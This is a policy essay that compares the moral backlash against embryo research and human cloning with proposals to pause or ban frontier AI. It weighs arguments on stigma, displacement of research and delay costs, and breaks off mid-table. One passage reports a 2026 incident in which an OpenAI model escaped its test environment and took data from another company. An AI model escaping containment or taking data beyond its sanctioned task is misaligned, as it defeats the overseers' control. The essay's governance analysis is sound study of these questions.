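# What the controversies over embryo research and cloning predict about moral backlash against frontier AI

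## What was restricted in embryo research and cloning, and what is proposed for AI

Embryonic stem cell research and human cloning became matters of public dispute in the late 1990s, after scientists cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996 and grew the first lasting cultures of human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Many people held that destroying embryos or copying people was wrong in itself, whatever its risk or expense, and that those who did it deserved blame. Governments responded to this moral backlash with criminal bans, licensing systems and limits on public funding. The rules differed widely between countries, and some researchers and patients chose where to go accordingly (jurisdiction shopping).

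People who want to halt the development of the most capable AI systems now cite the history of embryo research and cloning as evidence that a society can reject a technology on moral grounds, while their critics argue from the same history that the work continues elsewhere. To judge between them, we need to know what governments forbade and why.

### Stem cells and nuclear transfer

Human embryonic stem cells can become any type of cell in the body. They come from an embryo a few days old, when it is a hollow ball called a blastocyst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Stem Cell Research*, a blastocyst typically has 200 to 250 cells on day five, most of them in an outer layer, with a clump of 30 to 34 inside. Researchers want the inner cells, and obtaining them has normally meant destroying the embryo, because researchers remove the outer layer and the embryo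 cannot develop without it. The NIH primer *Stem Cell Basics* explains that the embryos are donated by fertility clinic patients who have had eggs fertilised in the laboratory (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF).

In the right conditions, an embryo's inner cells keep multiplying and form a stem cell line, which can supply many laboratories. Most scientists who study these cells work with a line that somebody else derived and never handle an embryo. The law can therefore treat destroying the embryo and using the cells as separate acts, and American funding rules have depended on that distinction.

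Cloning here means nuclear transfer. Researchers replace an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of a body cell, then use chemicals or an electric current to start the egg dividing. The resulting embryo has the same DNA as the donor of the body cell, except for a small amount outside the nucleus that comes from the egg. A team led by the biologist Ian Wilmut at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used this procedure to produce Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The team started with 277 eggs and got 29 embryos and one lamb, according to *Pure Cloning* (Takala and Häyry, 2025).

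The two kinds of cloning differ in what happens to the embryo next. In reproductive cloning, doctors would transfer it to a woman's uterus to produce a child. In research cloning, scientists keep it in the laboratory and study it or take it apart for stem cells. Research cloning is attractive because cells from an embryo cloned from a patient would carry the patient's genes. The patient's immune system would be less likely to reject them, and scientists could also watch an inherited disease develop in a dish.

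Even these names are disputed. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, declined to use the usual labels and wrote of "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research". In its report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), members observed that embryos cloned for research are "no different from those that could be implanted". *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, part of a 2015 New Atlantis report that argues for a ban on both kinds, goes further and calls the distinction "spurious" on the grounds that all cloning is reproductive.

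### The dispute over embryos

The central objection to deriving embryonic stem cells is that it is wrong to intentionally kill an innocent human being, and that a human embryo is one. Most of the debate is about whether an embryo is an innocent human being, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers several rounds of it.

Opponents of embryo research hold that a human being begins at fertilisation. Critics point out that an embryo can split into identical twins until about day 14 or 15, and the twins cannot both be the same individual as the original embryo. But the possibility of splitting does not show that the embryo is not already an individual. When philosophers imagine adults splitting in two, they do not conclude that adults are not individuals. Another criticism is that the early embryo is only a bundle of cells, which start to work together as an organism around day 16. The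 cells must coordinate to some extent before then, or they would all develop in the same way, but biology cannot settle how much coordination makes an organism.

Even if the embryo is a human being, it may not have a right to life. Many philosophers tie that right to mental capacities such as reasoning or self-awareness, which a five-day embryo plainly lacks. Newborn babies lack them too, which is a difficulty for this view. Opponents of the research say that embryo, baby and adult share one rational nature at different stages of development. Supporters reply that this nature is only a potential, and that a potential person need not have the rights of an actual one. The cloning of Dolly the sheep complicated the appeal to potential. If a body cell can in principle grow into a person, given an egg and a womb, then potential alone would oblige us to protect skin cells. Opponents answer that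 an embryo, unlike a skin cell, develops by its own power if nothing interferes. Supporters respond that a frozen embryo in a clinic needs somebody to thaw it and a woman willing to carry it.

Many people take a middle position, regarding the embryo as more than tissue but less than a person. They often accept research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, which clinics would otherwise discard, but reject creating embryos for research because that treats them merely as a means. Writers on both sides argue that this distinction is hard to defend, because if killing an embryo is wrong, it is wrong wherever the embryo came from.

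The case for the research begins with the patients it might help. In *Moral Status, Moral Value, and Human Embryos*, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock writes that the cells might one day help to treat conditions including Parkinson's disease, diabetes, cancer and spinal cord injury. She calls the number of people who might benefit a strong argument for doing and funding the work. Members of the President's Council who favoured research cloning spoke of a duty to relieve suffering, strongest for doctors and researchers. The Council also listed "the freedom and value of biomedical inquiry" among the things at stake, a consideration that does not depend on any particular cure.

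A further question, which has mattered more to policy than to philosophy, is whether a scientist who uses an existing embryonic stem cell line shares in the wrong of making it, if it was a wrong. Defenders of such use compare the scientist to a surgeon who transplants a murder victim's organs. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops argued in 2001 that success with existing lines would create demand for thousands more. That prediction could be mistaken, since scientists might also learn from the same research how to do without embryos.

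### The dispute over cloned children

Reproductive cloning met much broader opposition, and nearly everyone shared the objection that it was unsafe. When the President's Council wrote in 2002, more than 90 percent of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals ended without a live birth, and the survivors had high rates of deformity. The Council also argued that the problem was not temporary, because the experiments that might make cloning safe for children would themselves be unethical. But Takala and Häyry report that researchers had produced healthy cloned macaques by 2020, and they expect philosophers who judge by outcomes to drop their opposition once the risk is low enough. Some defenders of cloning argue that even a risky procedure does not wrong a child who could not have existed otherwise and has a life worth living.

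The remaining objections concern dignity, and better technique would not remove them. A cloned child might grow up in the shadow of the person whose genes it shares. Parents who choose a whole genome in advance might come to see the child as something they had ordered. A woman who cloned herself would be her daughter's genetic twin. The replies collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* rely heavily on identical twins, who share their genes but are still distinct people and see themselves as distinct. Another reply is that parents already have children for self-interested reasons, and we generally judge them by how they treat the child. The comparison with twins is limited, though, because twins are the same age and neither raises the other.

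Leon Kass, the bioethicist who later chaired the President's Council, argued in 1997 that revulsion at human cloning may express wisdom that people cannot fully explain. Takala and Häyry doubt that the feeling is universal or fixed, and note that indignation at the first IVF birth in 1978 wore off.

Reproductive choice is an argument against banning cloning. Cloning could give infertile people, single people and same-sex couples a genetically related child without using donor sperm or the genes in a donor's egg. People who believe in a right to decide how to reproduce think a ban needs a stronger justification than unease.

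The President's Council unanimously recommended a ban on reproductive cloning but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning*. People who reject every claim about the moral status of embryos can still object to experimenting on a future child. The main argument against research cloning concerned the embryo's moral status, and two other arguments supported it. One was that cloning needs large numbers of human eggs, and collecting them carries risks for women. The South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang, whose 2004 claim to have cloned human embryos was fraudulent, had pressed junior members of his laboratory to donate eggs. The other argument was that research cloning would lead to cloned children, which Britain and Belgium addressed by allowing the research but prohibiting the transfer of a cloned embryo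 to a uterus.

### What governments did, 1997 to 2026

One American rule is older than the cloning debate. Since 1995 Congress has attached to the yearly budget a condition, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, that bars federal money for research in which embryos are created or destroyed. It is a spending rider, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. The main events after that were these:

- February 1997: Wilmut's team announces Dolly, born the previous July. Soon afterwards President Clinton bars federal money for cloning human beings and asks private laboratories for a voluntary moratorium.
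- November 1998: James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin announces the first human embryonic stem cell lines.
- August 2001: President Bush allows federal money for research on such cells for the first time, but only on lines that already exist. Work on newer lines stays legal with other money.
- 2005: The UN General Assembly adopts a declaration that asks member states to outlaw human cloning, whether for children or for research, "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity". It is not binding. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* counts 84 countries in favour, with Britain, India and South Korea among those against.
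- 2006–07: Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turns adult cells, first from mice and then from people, back into a state like that of embryonic stem cells by activating four genes. These reprogrammed cells require no embryo.
- March 2009: President Obama ends the 2001 limit. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, approves the first lines under new rules that December.
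- January 2026: NIH stops funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions, and a day later pauses the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines.

The two measures of January 2026 had different justifications. For the fetal tissue rule, HHS (2026), the health department that includes NIH, cited both "the sanctity of human life" and the modernising of science. That rule covers tissue from aborted fetuses, not embryos. NIH (2026) gave a scientific reason for the stem cell pause, saying that reprogrammed cells are replacing embryonic stem cells in some research and that requests to approve new lines have fallen. Scientists may still use the 503 lines already approved.

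When NIH asked for comments, however, the National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations opened their reply with a moral argument about human dignity. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which represents nearly 5,000 scientists and others in the field, pointed to late-stage American trials of cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. It added that federal money already cannot pay for deriving stem cell lines, so new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed" (quoted in the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, 2026). That is right about federally funded derivation, but it does not answer the bishops' older point about demand, which concerns embryos that scientists destroy with private money.

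### The AI proposals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs them, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. An AI pause is a voluntary or legally required halt to developing models beyond some level. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. A superintelligence ban would prohibit developing AI that exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks, but could allow weaker systems. A voluntary pause roughly resembles Clinton's 1997 request, and a superintelligence ban roughly resembles the laws that forbid a cloned pregnancy but permit the laboratory technique. Limits on compute would restrict a scarce input, somewhat as rules against paying egg donors do. The 2001 funding limit has no close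 equivalent in AI, because private companies pay for most frontier AI.

### Prevented, delayed or displaced

A restriction can prevent work from being done anywhere, delay it, or displace it to other places, people or sources of funding. The same rule may do all three to different parts of a field.

Displacement, delay and prevention can in principle be distinguished by counting papers. Suppose, using invented figures, that without any limit a country would publish 40 papers a year on some subject and the rest of the world 60. Under the limit, the country publishes 25 and the rest of the world 69. Other countries have made up nine of the 15 papers the country lost, so 60 percent of the shortfall is displacement. The other six are missing from the world total each year. If the country publishes more than expected after the limit ends, until it has made up the gap, those six were delayed. If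 it never does, they were prevented. These cases can't be distinguished from national figures alone, though people on both sides tend to quote those figures.

Displacement from one funder to another is harder to spot, because the number of papers may stay the same while the source of funding changes. In 2004, for instance, a California ballot initiative committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, including research cloning, while the federal limit was in force. If a scientist switches from embryonic to reprogrammed cells, the embryo work counts as prevented rather than displaced because it was never done, even if the scientist reaches the same medical goal.

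All such calculations depend on an expected outcome, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Analysts usually estimate it from a similar field or country that had no restriction, and the estimate is only as good as the match. A simple before-and-after comparison can miss a rule's effect entirely. The NIH last approved a new line in December 2023, more than two years before its pause began. If its registry gains no lines in 2026 and 2027, the comparison would show no effect, even if scientists derived lines in those years that they could not use with federal money.

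## The case that moral condemnation can stop a technology

The number of cloned people seems to be a simpler measure than a count of papers, because as far as anyone knows, it is zero.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, relied on that number in October 2025 in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, an interview about a public call to ban superintelligence until experts agree that it is safe to develop. Asked whether regulation was still possible, he replied that history contradicts the view that companies will build anything that brings enough profit and power. There would be a lot of money in making a million copies of someone and improving their DNA along the way, he said, but scientists and the public found the idea "just disgusting" and feared losing control over the human species. He said cloning "got super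 stigmatized and eventually banned", that nobody meets clones on the street, and that "we can do it again".

A single profitable technology left unbuilt for moral reasons would show that profit does not make a technology inevitable. For *The myth of technological inevitability* (2024), the media scholar David Karpf went through issues of the magazine WIRED from 1997 to 2002 and found repeated claims that cloning was inevitable. Richard Seed, a physicist who had promised to clone a person before any ban could pass, wrote there that "There's no way you can stop science." A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within 12 months.

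It is harder to show that disgust stopped cloning. Tegmark's history is loose, since he places the public discussion in the 1970s, long before Dolly. There may also have been little profit to resist. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?* quotes the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge as saying, "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it."

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute chose a different precedent when it asked for a six-month pause in 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. Scientists halted these experiments over possible hazards, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California prohibited some of them and set rules for the rest. The institute credits the conference with "huge progress in biotechnology".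 That pause was over safety and ended when scientists had rules they trusted, but disgust has no such end point. Tegmark's own proposal is closer to Asilomar. The podcast host Liron Shapira, introducing him at a debate in November 2025, described it as a ban until there is consensus on safety and strong public support. If a taboo held the ban in place, it might be hard to lift even after engineers had solved the safety problem.

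### How stigma would reach the laboratories

Tegmark's argument doesn't explain how disgust stops people from creating clones, or would stop them from creating superintelligence. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried to explain this in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), which he wrote for an essay contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person can. Miller points out that the date depends on how hard the technical problem is and on how much talent, money and hardware people devote to it. Forecasters mostly argue about the difficulty and assume that the resources will keep growing. Miller thinks an angry public could take those resources away, so he tries to forecast public anger.

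He thinks much of the groundwork exists already, because stories since *Frankenstein* have taught people to fear artificial beings. What is missing is a set of events that connect the old fear to real products, and he expects these to involve jobs, sex and violence:

- **Jobs.** AI may replace lawyers, accountants and programmers before it replaces manual workers. These people are educated and politically active, and losing their jobs would give them time to organise. Miller expects this within about 5 to 20 years.
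- **Sex.** Deepfake pornography and artificial partners made to order would offend religious conservatives and feminists alike. Developers might come to look like traders in digital slaves.
- **Violence.** Terrorists could hack self-driving cars, and stalkers could send drones after their victims. The public might notice that AI was what these attacks had in common.

A lot depends on that last step. AI has many uses, and companies that make neither pornography nor weapons can join in condemning those that do. The public could then despise particular products without thinking worse of the research behind them. Many people are already angry about AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup survey in which the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent by March 2026.

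Miller thinks that if the public came to see AI research itself as evil, it could cut off four things the research needs, starting with talent. Friends would drop AI researchers, spouses would leave them and landlords would turn them away. Researchers in long-disputed fields such as behaviour genetics have learned to live with hostility, but AI researchers are used to prestige and could easily find well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity. The economist Matt Clancy gives an independent reason to take this seriously in *When technology goes bad*. Frontier research requires ever larger teams of specialists, so anyone who wants to invent something harmful must find collaborators in secret.

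AI would lose investors next. Many investors already avoid tobacco, weapons and gambling, and Miller argues that moral disgust works like contagion, so a large company would share the taint of a small AI laboratory it owned. Some shareholders would sell, the share price would fall, and traders would bet on a further fall. Eventually the company would close the laboratory, sell it, or lose control to a buyer who would get rid of it. Miller concedes that a few contrarians might buy the cheap shares. This concession seems larger than he makes it sound, since a handful of very rich contrarians could keep a laboratory going.

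Suppliers are the third resource. To protect their reputations, chip sellers, cloud providers, banks, law firms and recruiters might refuse to serve AI developers, as some firms already avoid drug dealers and pornographers.

The last is legal permission. Miller's most important claim for policy is that stigma has to come before regulation can hold. He writes that the horror of mustard gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons, and that stigma against cloning in the 1990s made it fairly easy to ban cloning. American cannabis laws loosened as disapproval faded. He also expects much of the enforcement to come from people who think a project is evil and report colleagues and neighbours who work on it. He concludes, "Without global moral stigmatization of AI, global regulation of AI is probably impossible."

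### The technologies nobody built

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that stopping a technology takes the improbable degree of worldwide agreement that Miller's account may seem to require. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, notes that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic alteration of people, though they signed no pact about it and could have gained an advantage. If enough people condemn AI progress, she argues, their disapproval will "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". She also thinks that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, when bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands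 of Americans a year.

Restraint seems to be common, yet many people think it impossible. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas blames the historical record. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but weapons that were never built get little attention. Few people have heard, for example, that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas adds that when historians do notice that a state gave up a technology, they tend to assume it could never have worked, and so they do not count the decision as restraint.

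This is a good reason to think that restraint is more common than it looks, but it is weaker evidence of moral restraint. Maas finds that states often dropped projects because of cost, infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and only "in a few cases" because of genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. He is also cautious about AI, because he thinks the conditions that made past restraint easier are absent or weaker there. Restraint was easier where a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, or where one institution controlled it.

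AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases of moral restraint, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. A company that drops a product because it doesn't work, or because it endangers only the company, does not count. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from all three.

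Geoengineering involves the largest sums. Cooling the planet artificially might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. They object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. American safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold, so engineers built fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper. Infecting volunteers might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but researchers ran the first such covid trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards take the blame if a trial they approve goes wrong, but get little blame if they stop one that would have saved lives.

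Even so, AI Impacts acknowledges a serious weakness in its cases, which is that it is often unclear who would have profited. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can sell, and a vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a month or two earlier. A company may find it fairly easy to forgo a technology worth a trillion dollars to the world if the company would receive little of that value. AI Impacts expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

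### What the view predicts for AI

On this view, moral backlash should have visible effects before any law passes. Skilled people would start to turn down jobs at AI companies, and investors and suppliers would withdraw. Bans would follow in many countries, without a treaty to coordinate them. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. If Miller is right, such laws will hold only if most people already think building such a system is wrong. It would count against this view if moral disapproval became widespread and intense while hiring and investment at AI companies kept growing.

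The case also predicts that little of the restricted work will move abroad. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster does not usually move abroad when regulation destroys it. Countries building nuclear plants today still use designs from before 1970. Russia and China relaxed their rules during the pandemic and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so Heninger expects restrictions to work best on things that nobody has made yet.

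Heninger mainly argues against the fear that a long halt to AI would need a world police state or lead to economic collapse. He thinks it more likely that regulation would stifle one field while the rest of society carried on, as happened with nuclear power. Most of the pauses he cites have lasted about 50 years, and he admits there is much less evidence about longer ones. He also says that effective bans take a concerted effort. A reader of his post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* on the forum LessWrong objected that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and may recover its costs a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power.

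Partly restricting AI might not be enough. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a rule that halves their number does about half as much good as a ban. But AI Impacts points out that a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restrictions as strong as those on nuclear power would still fail.

### Chosen cases and uncertain causes

AI Impacts built its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by searching for technologies that people seem to have resisted. The list can show that resistance is possible, but not how often it works. If moral condemnation had stopped ten technologies, that would be an impressive record out of 20 condemned but a poor one out of 200, and nobody has compiled a list of all the technologies that societies have condemned. Maas is right that people forget the technologies nobody built, but they also forget condemnations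 that failed. Few people now think of IVF as a technology that moral outrage failed to stop. Only three cases on the AI Impacts list have been fully investigated. Human genetic engineering is one of eleven that are only plausible, and cloning has no entry of its own.

Stigma may not be what has prevented human reproductive cloning. In *'A real mystery'*, Henry Greely (2020) notes that some countries banned it before Dolly and many never did, yet nobody had announced an attempt in the nearly seven years since scientists proved they could clone human embryos. Bans therefore can't be the whole explanation. Stigma might be, because it crosses borders, but the danger to the child and the lack of any good reason to try would also explain the absence of clones.

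Karpf agrees with Tegmark that human cloning was never inevitable, but attributes its absence mostly to money and institutions. A team that cloned a child in secret would have to lie to its ethics board, and its university would fire everyone involved. Private investors rarely pay for basic research this uncertain, and Clinton had withheld federal money. These obstacles partly reflect moral disapproval, so Karpf's explanation overlaps with the moral one. But if condemnation stopped cloning by cutting off public money and university laboratories, it would have much less effect on AI, where the industry pays for its own research.

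Miller's claim that stigma must come first also has counterexamples, some from writers on his own side. The scientists at Asilomar accepted limits on recombinant DNA without anyone treating them as villains. Maas mentions that English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the machines. Their belief in a law was enough to deter them, without any stigma. Cannabis fits Miller's sequence better, though legalisation may have made the drug more respectable.

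A taboo that depends on a small community can also be fragile. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Taboos can also fail in secret, as when the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

Miller calls his essay a preliminary analysis and puts the likelihood of a strong enough backlash at "fairly high", without giving a number. He warns that violence almost always damages the cause it is meant to serve, but a movement that taught people to see researchers as evil would have trouble ruling it out. Calling AI developers evil before most people agree also forces onlookers to decide which side is unreasonable, and they may choose the accusers. The essay takes no position on whether a backlash would be good, but Miller is not a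 neutral forecaster. Two months earlier, commenting on *FLI open letter* (2023), a forum post about the call for a pause, he wrote that he had signed the call and "strongly" supported it. His hopes for an international agreement depend on the public in both the United States and China turning against AI, but he does not separately estimate how likely that is in China.

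## The case that restrictions move the work, and that AI is unlike cloning

Many critics of an AI pause think human cloning was easy to give up. If they are right, the absence of human clones proves little about AI. They add that limits on research mostly change where scientists do it and who pays, so a country that condemns AI would lose the industry without stopping the technology.

### Barnett and Colbourn on the cloning precedent

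In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He objects that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, because any country that broke the pause could grow very rich, much as tax havens profit from other countries' taxes. Greg Colbourn, who supports an indefinite pause, replied in the comments that a strong enough taboo would be enough without one, and asked how many human clones had been born in a world without a police state. Barnett allowed that a taboo might hold AI back for decades, but thought it improbable.

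Barnett noted that several well-funded companies were already trying to build AGI. He didn't think that had ever been true of human cloning, though he said he could be wrong. The cloning business was small. Karpf describes one firm, Infigen, whose president insisted in 2001 that somebody must already be cloning people because it was "too bloody easy". Infigen seems to have depended mainly on patent lawsuits for money, and it shut down after losing one in 2003. Colbourn replied to Barnett that eugenics was popular in polite society until the Nazis came along. Respectable projects can become shameful, but it took mass murder to discredit eugenics. Events since 2023 have strengthened Barnett's point. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reports that Meta offered a single AI researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added half a billion more. Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs,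 also sees a weakness here, because the field depends on a few people whom money can't quickly replace. Geoffrey Miller expects a taboo to drive those people away.

Barnett also compared costs, roughly estimating that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars. Based on an estimate of the computation in a human brain, training an AI as capable as a person should eventually take about 10^24 arithmetic operations. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023, though such a system is still a projection. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about three and a half halvings would cancel the increase, which would take seven to ten years, or less with better algorithms. This calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the ban, but Colbourn expected governments to halt hardware development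 too.

Colbourn's answer does not deal with copying. Once somebody has trained a model, anyone with the file can run it on other machines, so one rich defector would be enough to undermine a ban. Cloning a child makes the next one easier to clone only by adding to what scientists know. Developers have since released many capable models for anyone to download, and a later ban could not remove the copies people already have.

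Barnett argued that the payoff from AI is probably much greater than the payoff from cloning and comes much sooner. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) develop the point in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They accept that cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample" to their view that nobody can forgo a technology with large advantages. But they argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a real edge, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. Drago objects that no case could disprove their theory, since they can always say that a technology people gave up did not offer enough. The objection is fair, but the slow return on cloning doesn't depend on the theory, because a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other.

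Colbourn thought the payoff was an illusion because he expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe before it made anyone rich. In his view, countries would be refraining from suicide, which should be easier than giving up wealth. If a country did grow rich safely, it would have solved the safety problem and would no longer need the pause. AI has become much more useful since then without a catastrophe. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that researchers across the university uniformly describe AI as transforming their fields. This supports Barnett on how soon the benefits arrive, but Colbourn's fear was about more powerful systems, which nobody has tested.

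Barnett also argues that a taboo would have to cover things people think are fine, because the chips that train AI also run video games. Colbourn answered that governments need only ban very large concentrations of chips, at least at first, but Kaplan points out that large data centres also stream films and process shopping orders. However, innocent uses didn't prevent cloning laws. Britain allowed research cloning but banned placing a cloned embryo in a uterus. An AI law needs a similar limit, and the size of a training run is the obvious candidate.

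Software is also hard to find disgusting, and Barnett doubted that many people were repelled by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Colbourn said people might be repelled once AI controlled robots that could do their jobs, perhaps in a year or two. The robots haven't arrived that soon, but anger about AI has grown anyway, as Gallup's survey of Gen Z showed. That weakens Barnett's point somewhat, though people can be angry about AI without finding it disgusting.

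Barnett expected that the world would never fully agree that AI was dangerous, because even a dangerous system would behave well at first. Colbourn conceded that this was "a massive problem" and hoped that agreement would not require a global catastrophe. In July 2026 news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and taken information from another company, Hugging Face. Kaplan found this reassuring, since OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attack, and the model then finished its task and reported back. The escape alarmed others, so Barnett's doubts about agreement look well founded.

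### How scientists get around a limit

Researchers who reject a rule often look for the easiest way around it without breaking it. The 2001 US limit on stem cell research applied to federal money, so scientists looked for other funding. Studies that count their papers reach different conclusions about how much research the country lost.

Avoiding the limit was expensive. According to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, anyone who wanted to study newer lines had to raise private funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said he was limiting his effort in the field. In *Follow the Money* (2005), Carl Gulbrandsen, whose institute distributed the Wisconsin cell lines, welcomed California's grants because they made companies more interested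 in the research. But he expected them to make it more expensive for other states to keep their scientists, and called state-by-state funding "a very poor public policy".

Scientists can respond to a rule before it takes effect or after it ends. Aaron Levine surveyed stem cell researchers in November 2010, after a temporary ban on federal funding. Georgia Tech, Levine's university, reports that the researchers were more likely to blame continuing uncertainty than the ban for substantial changes to their plans. Some had put off hiring or new projects. A privately funded AI company might care less about a short interruption, but one that expected a permanent ban might hurry to train its next model before it began.

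Barnett and colleagues give an older example of a failed restriction. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, where other countries used them to build industries. This is good evidence that a useful design is hard to keep within one country, but weaker evidence about a design that nobody has yet produced. Jeffrey Heninger had that second situation in mind when he argued that regulation works best on things not yet invented.

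### What delay costs patients and users

If restrictions hold work back, they harm the people who would have benefited from it. Barnett thinks advanced AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer and help cure diseases and ageing. He rejects a well-known argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a delay of over ten million years might be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by a single percentage point. Bostrom's calculation counts future people as much as living ones and treats two colonised galaxies as twice as good as one. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today would reach a very different conclusion, because most of them would die during a long delay. Barnett cites work by the economist Chad Jones in which a surprisingly high risk of extinction may be acceptable in exchange for faster AI.

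Kaplan relies on nearer-term benefits. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and Kaplan says self-driving vehicles could cut that toll by 80 to 90 percent. A ban on superintelligence would not have to cover self-driving vehicles, but Kaplan argues that no test separates superintelligence from other advanced AI, so regulators would have to stop all related research. The strength of this argument therefore depends on whether a law can draw a workable line, as cloning laws did by prohibiting the transfer of cloned embryos to a uterus.

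Christopher Caine and David Beier also find a hopeful precedent in biotechnology. In The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI* (2023), they recall predictions after Dolly that the world would be unrecognisable by 2025. They credit Senator Ted Kennedy with preventing excessive rules, which they say helped Massachusetts become a centre for new medicines. Beier is a venture capitalist and former biotechnology executive. We can't tell from one state's success how much harm stricter rules would have done. Caine and Beier also praise temporary pauses on some genome-editing research.

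Supporters of a pause can accept that regulation has drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the pause debate, reports their argument that regulation errs in a predictable direction, usually preventing bad things but also preventing good ones. The example is American nuclear power, where regulators avoided major accidents by stopping new plants. This simplifies the history, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and plants already under construction continued to open. But if the accident is human extinction, a rule that is too strict may still be worth having.

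Critics cannot claim at full strength both that restrictions only move the work and that they deprive the world of cures, because patients would have lost little if all the research had moved. Weaker versions of the two claims are compatible if some work moves, at extra cost, and some never happens. That position is more plausible than either claim alone, but critics who take it concede that restrictions can stop some work.

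### Nuclear material as the better precedent

Some people who want limits on AI would rather copy nuclear weapons control, which relies on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee AI.

President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2024) counts only ten that ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Dozens more could have built them. Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history, noting that many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts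 to prevent this. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about the future of AI are really philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and this dispute is a clear example.

Vermeer compares nuclear technology with three others by the features that affect how well governments can control them:

| Technology | Serious risk | Military and civilian use | Hard to enter | Physical assets to control | Result |
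|---|---|---|---|---|---|
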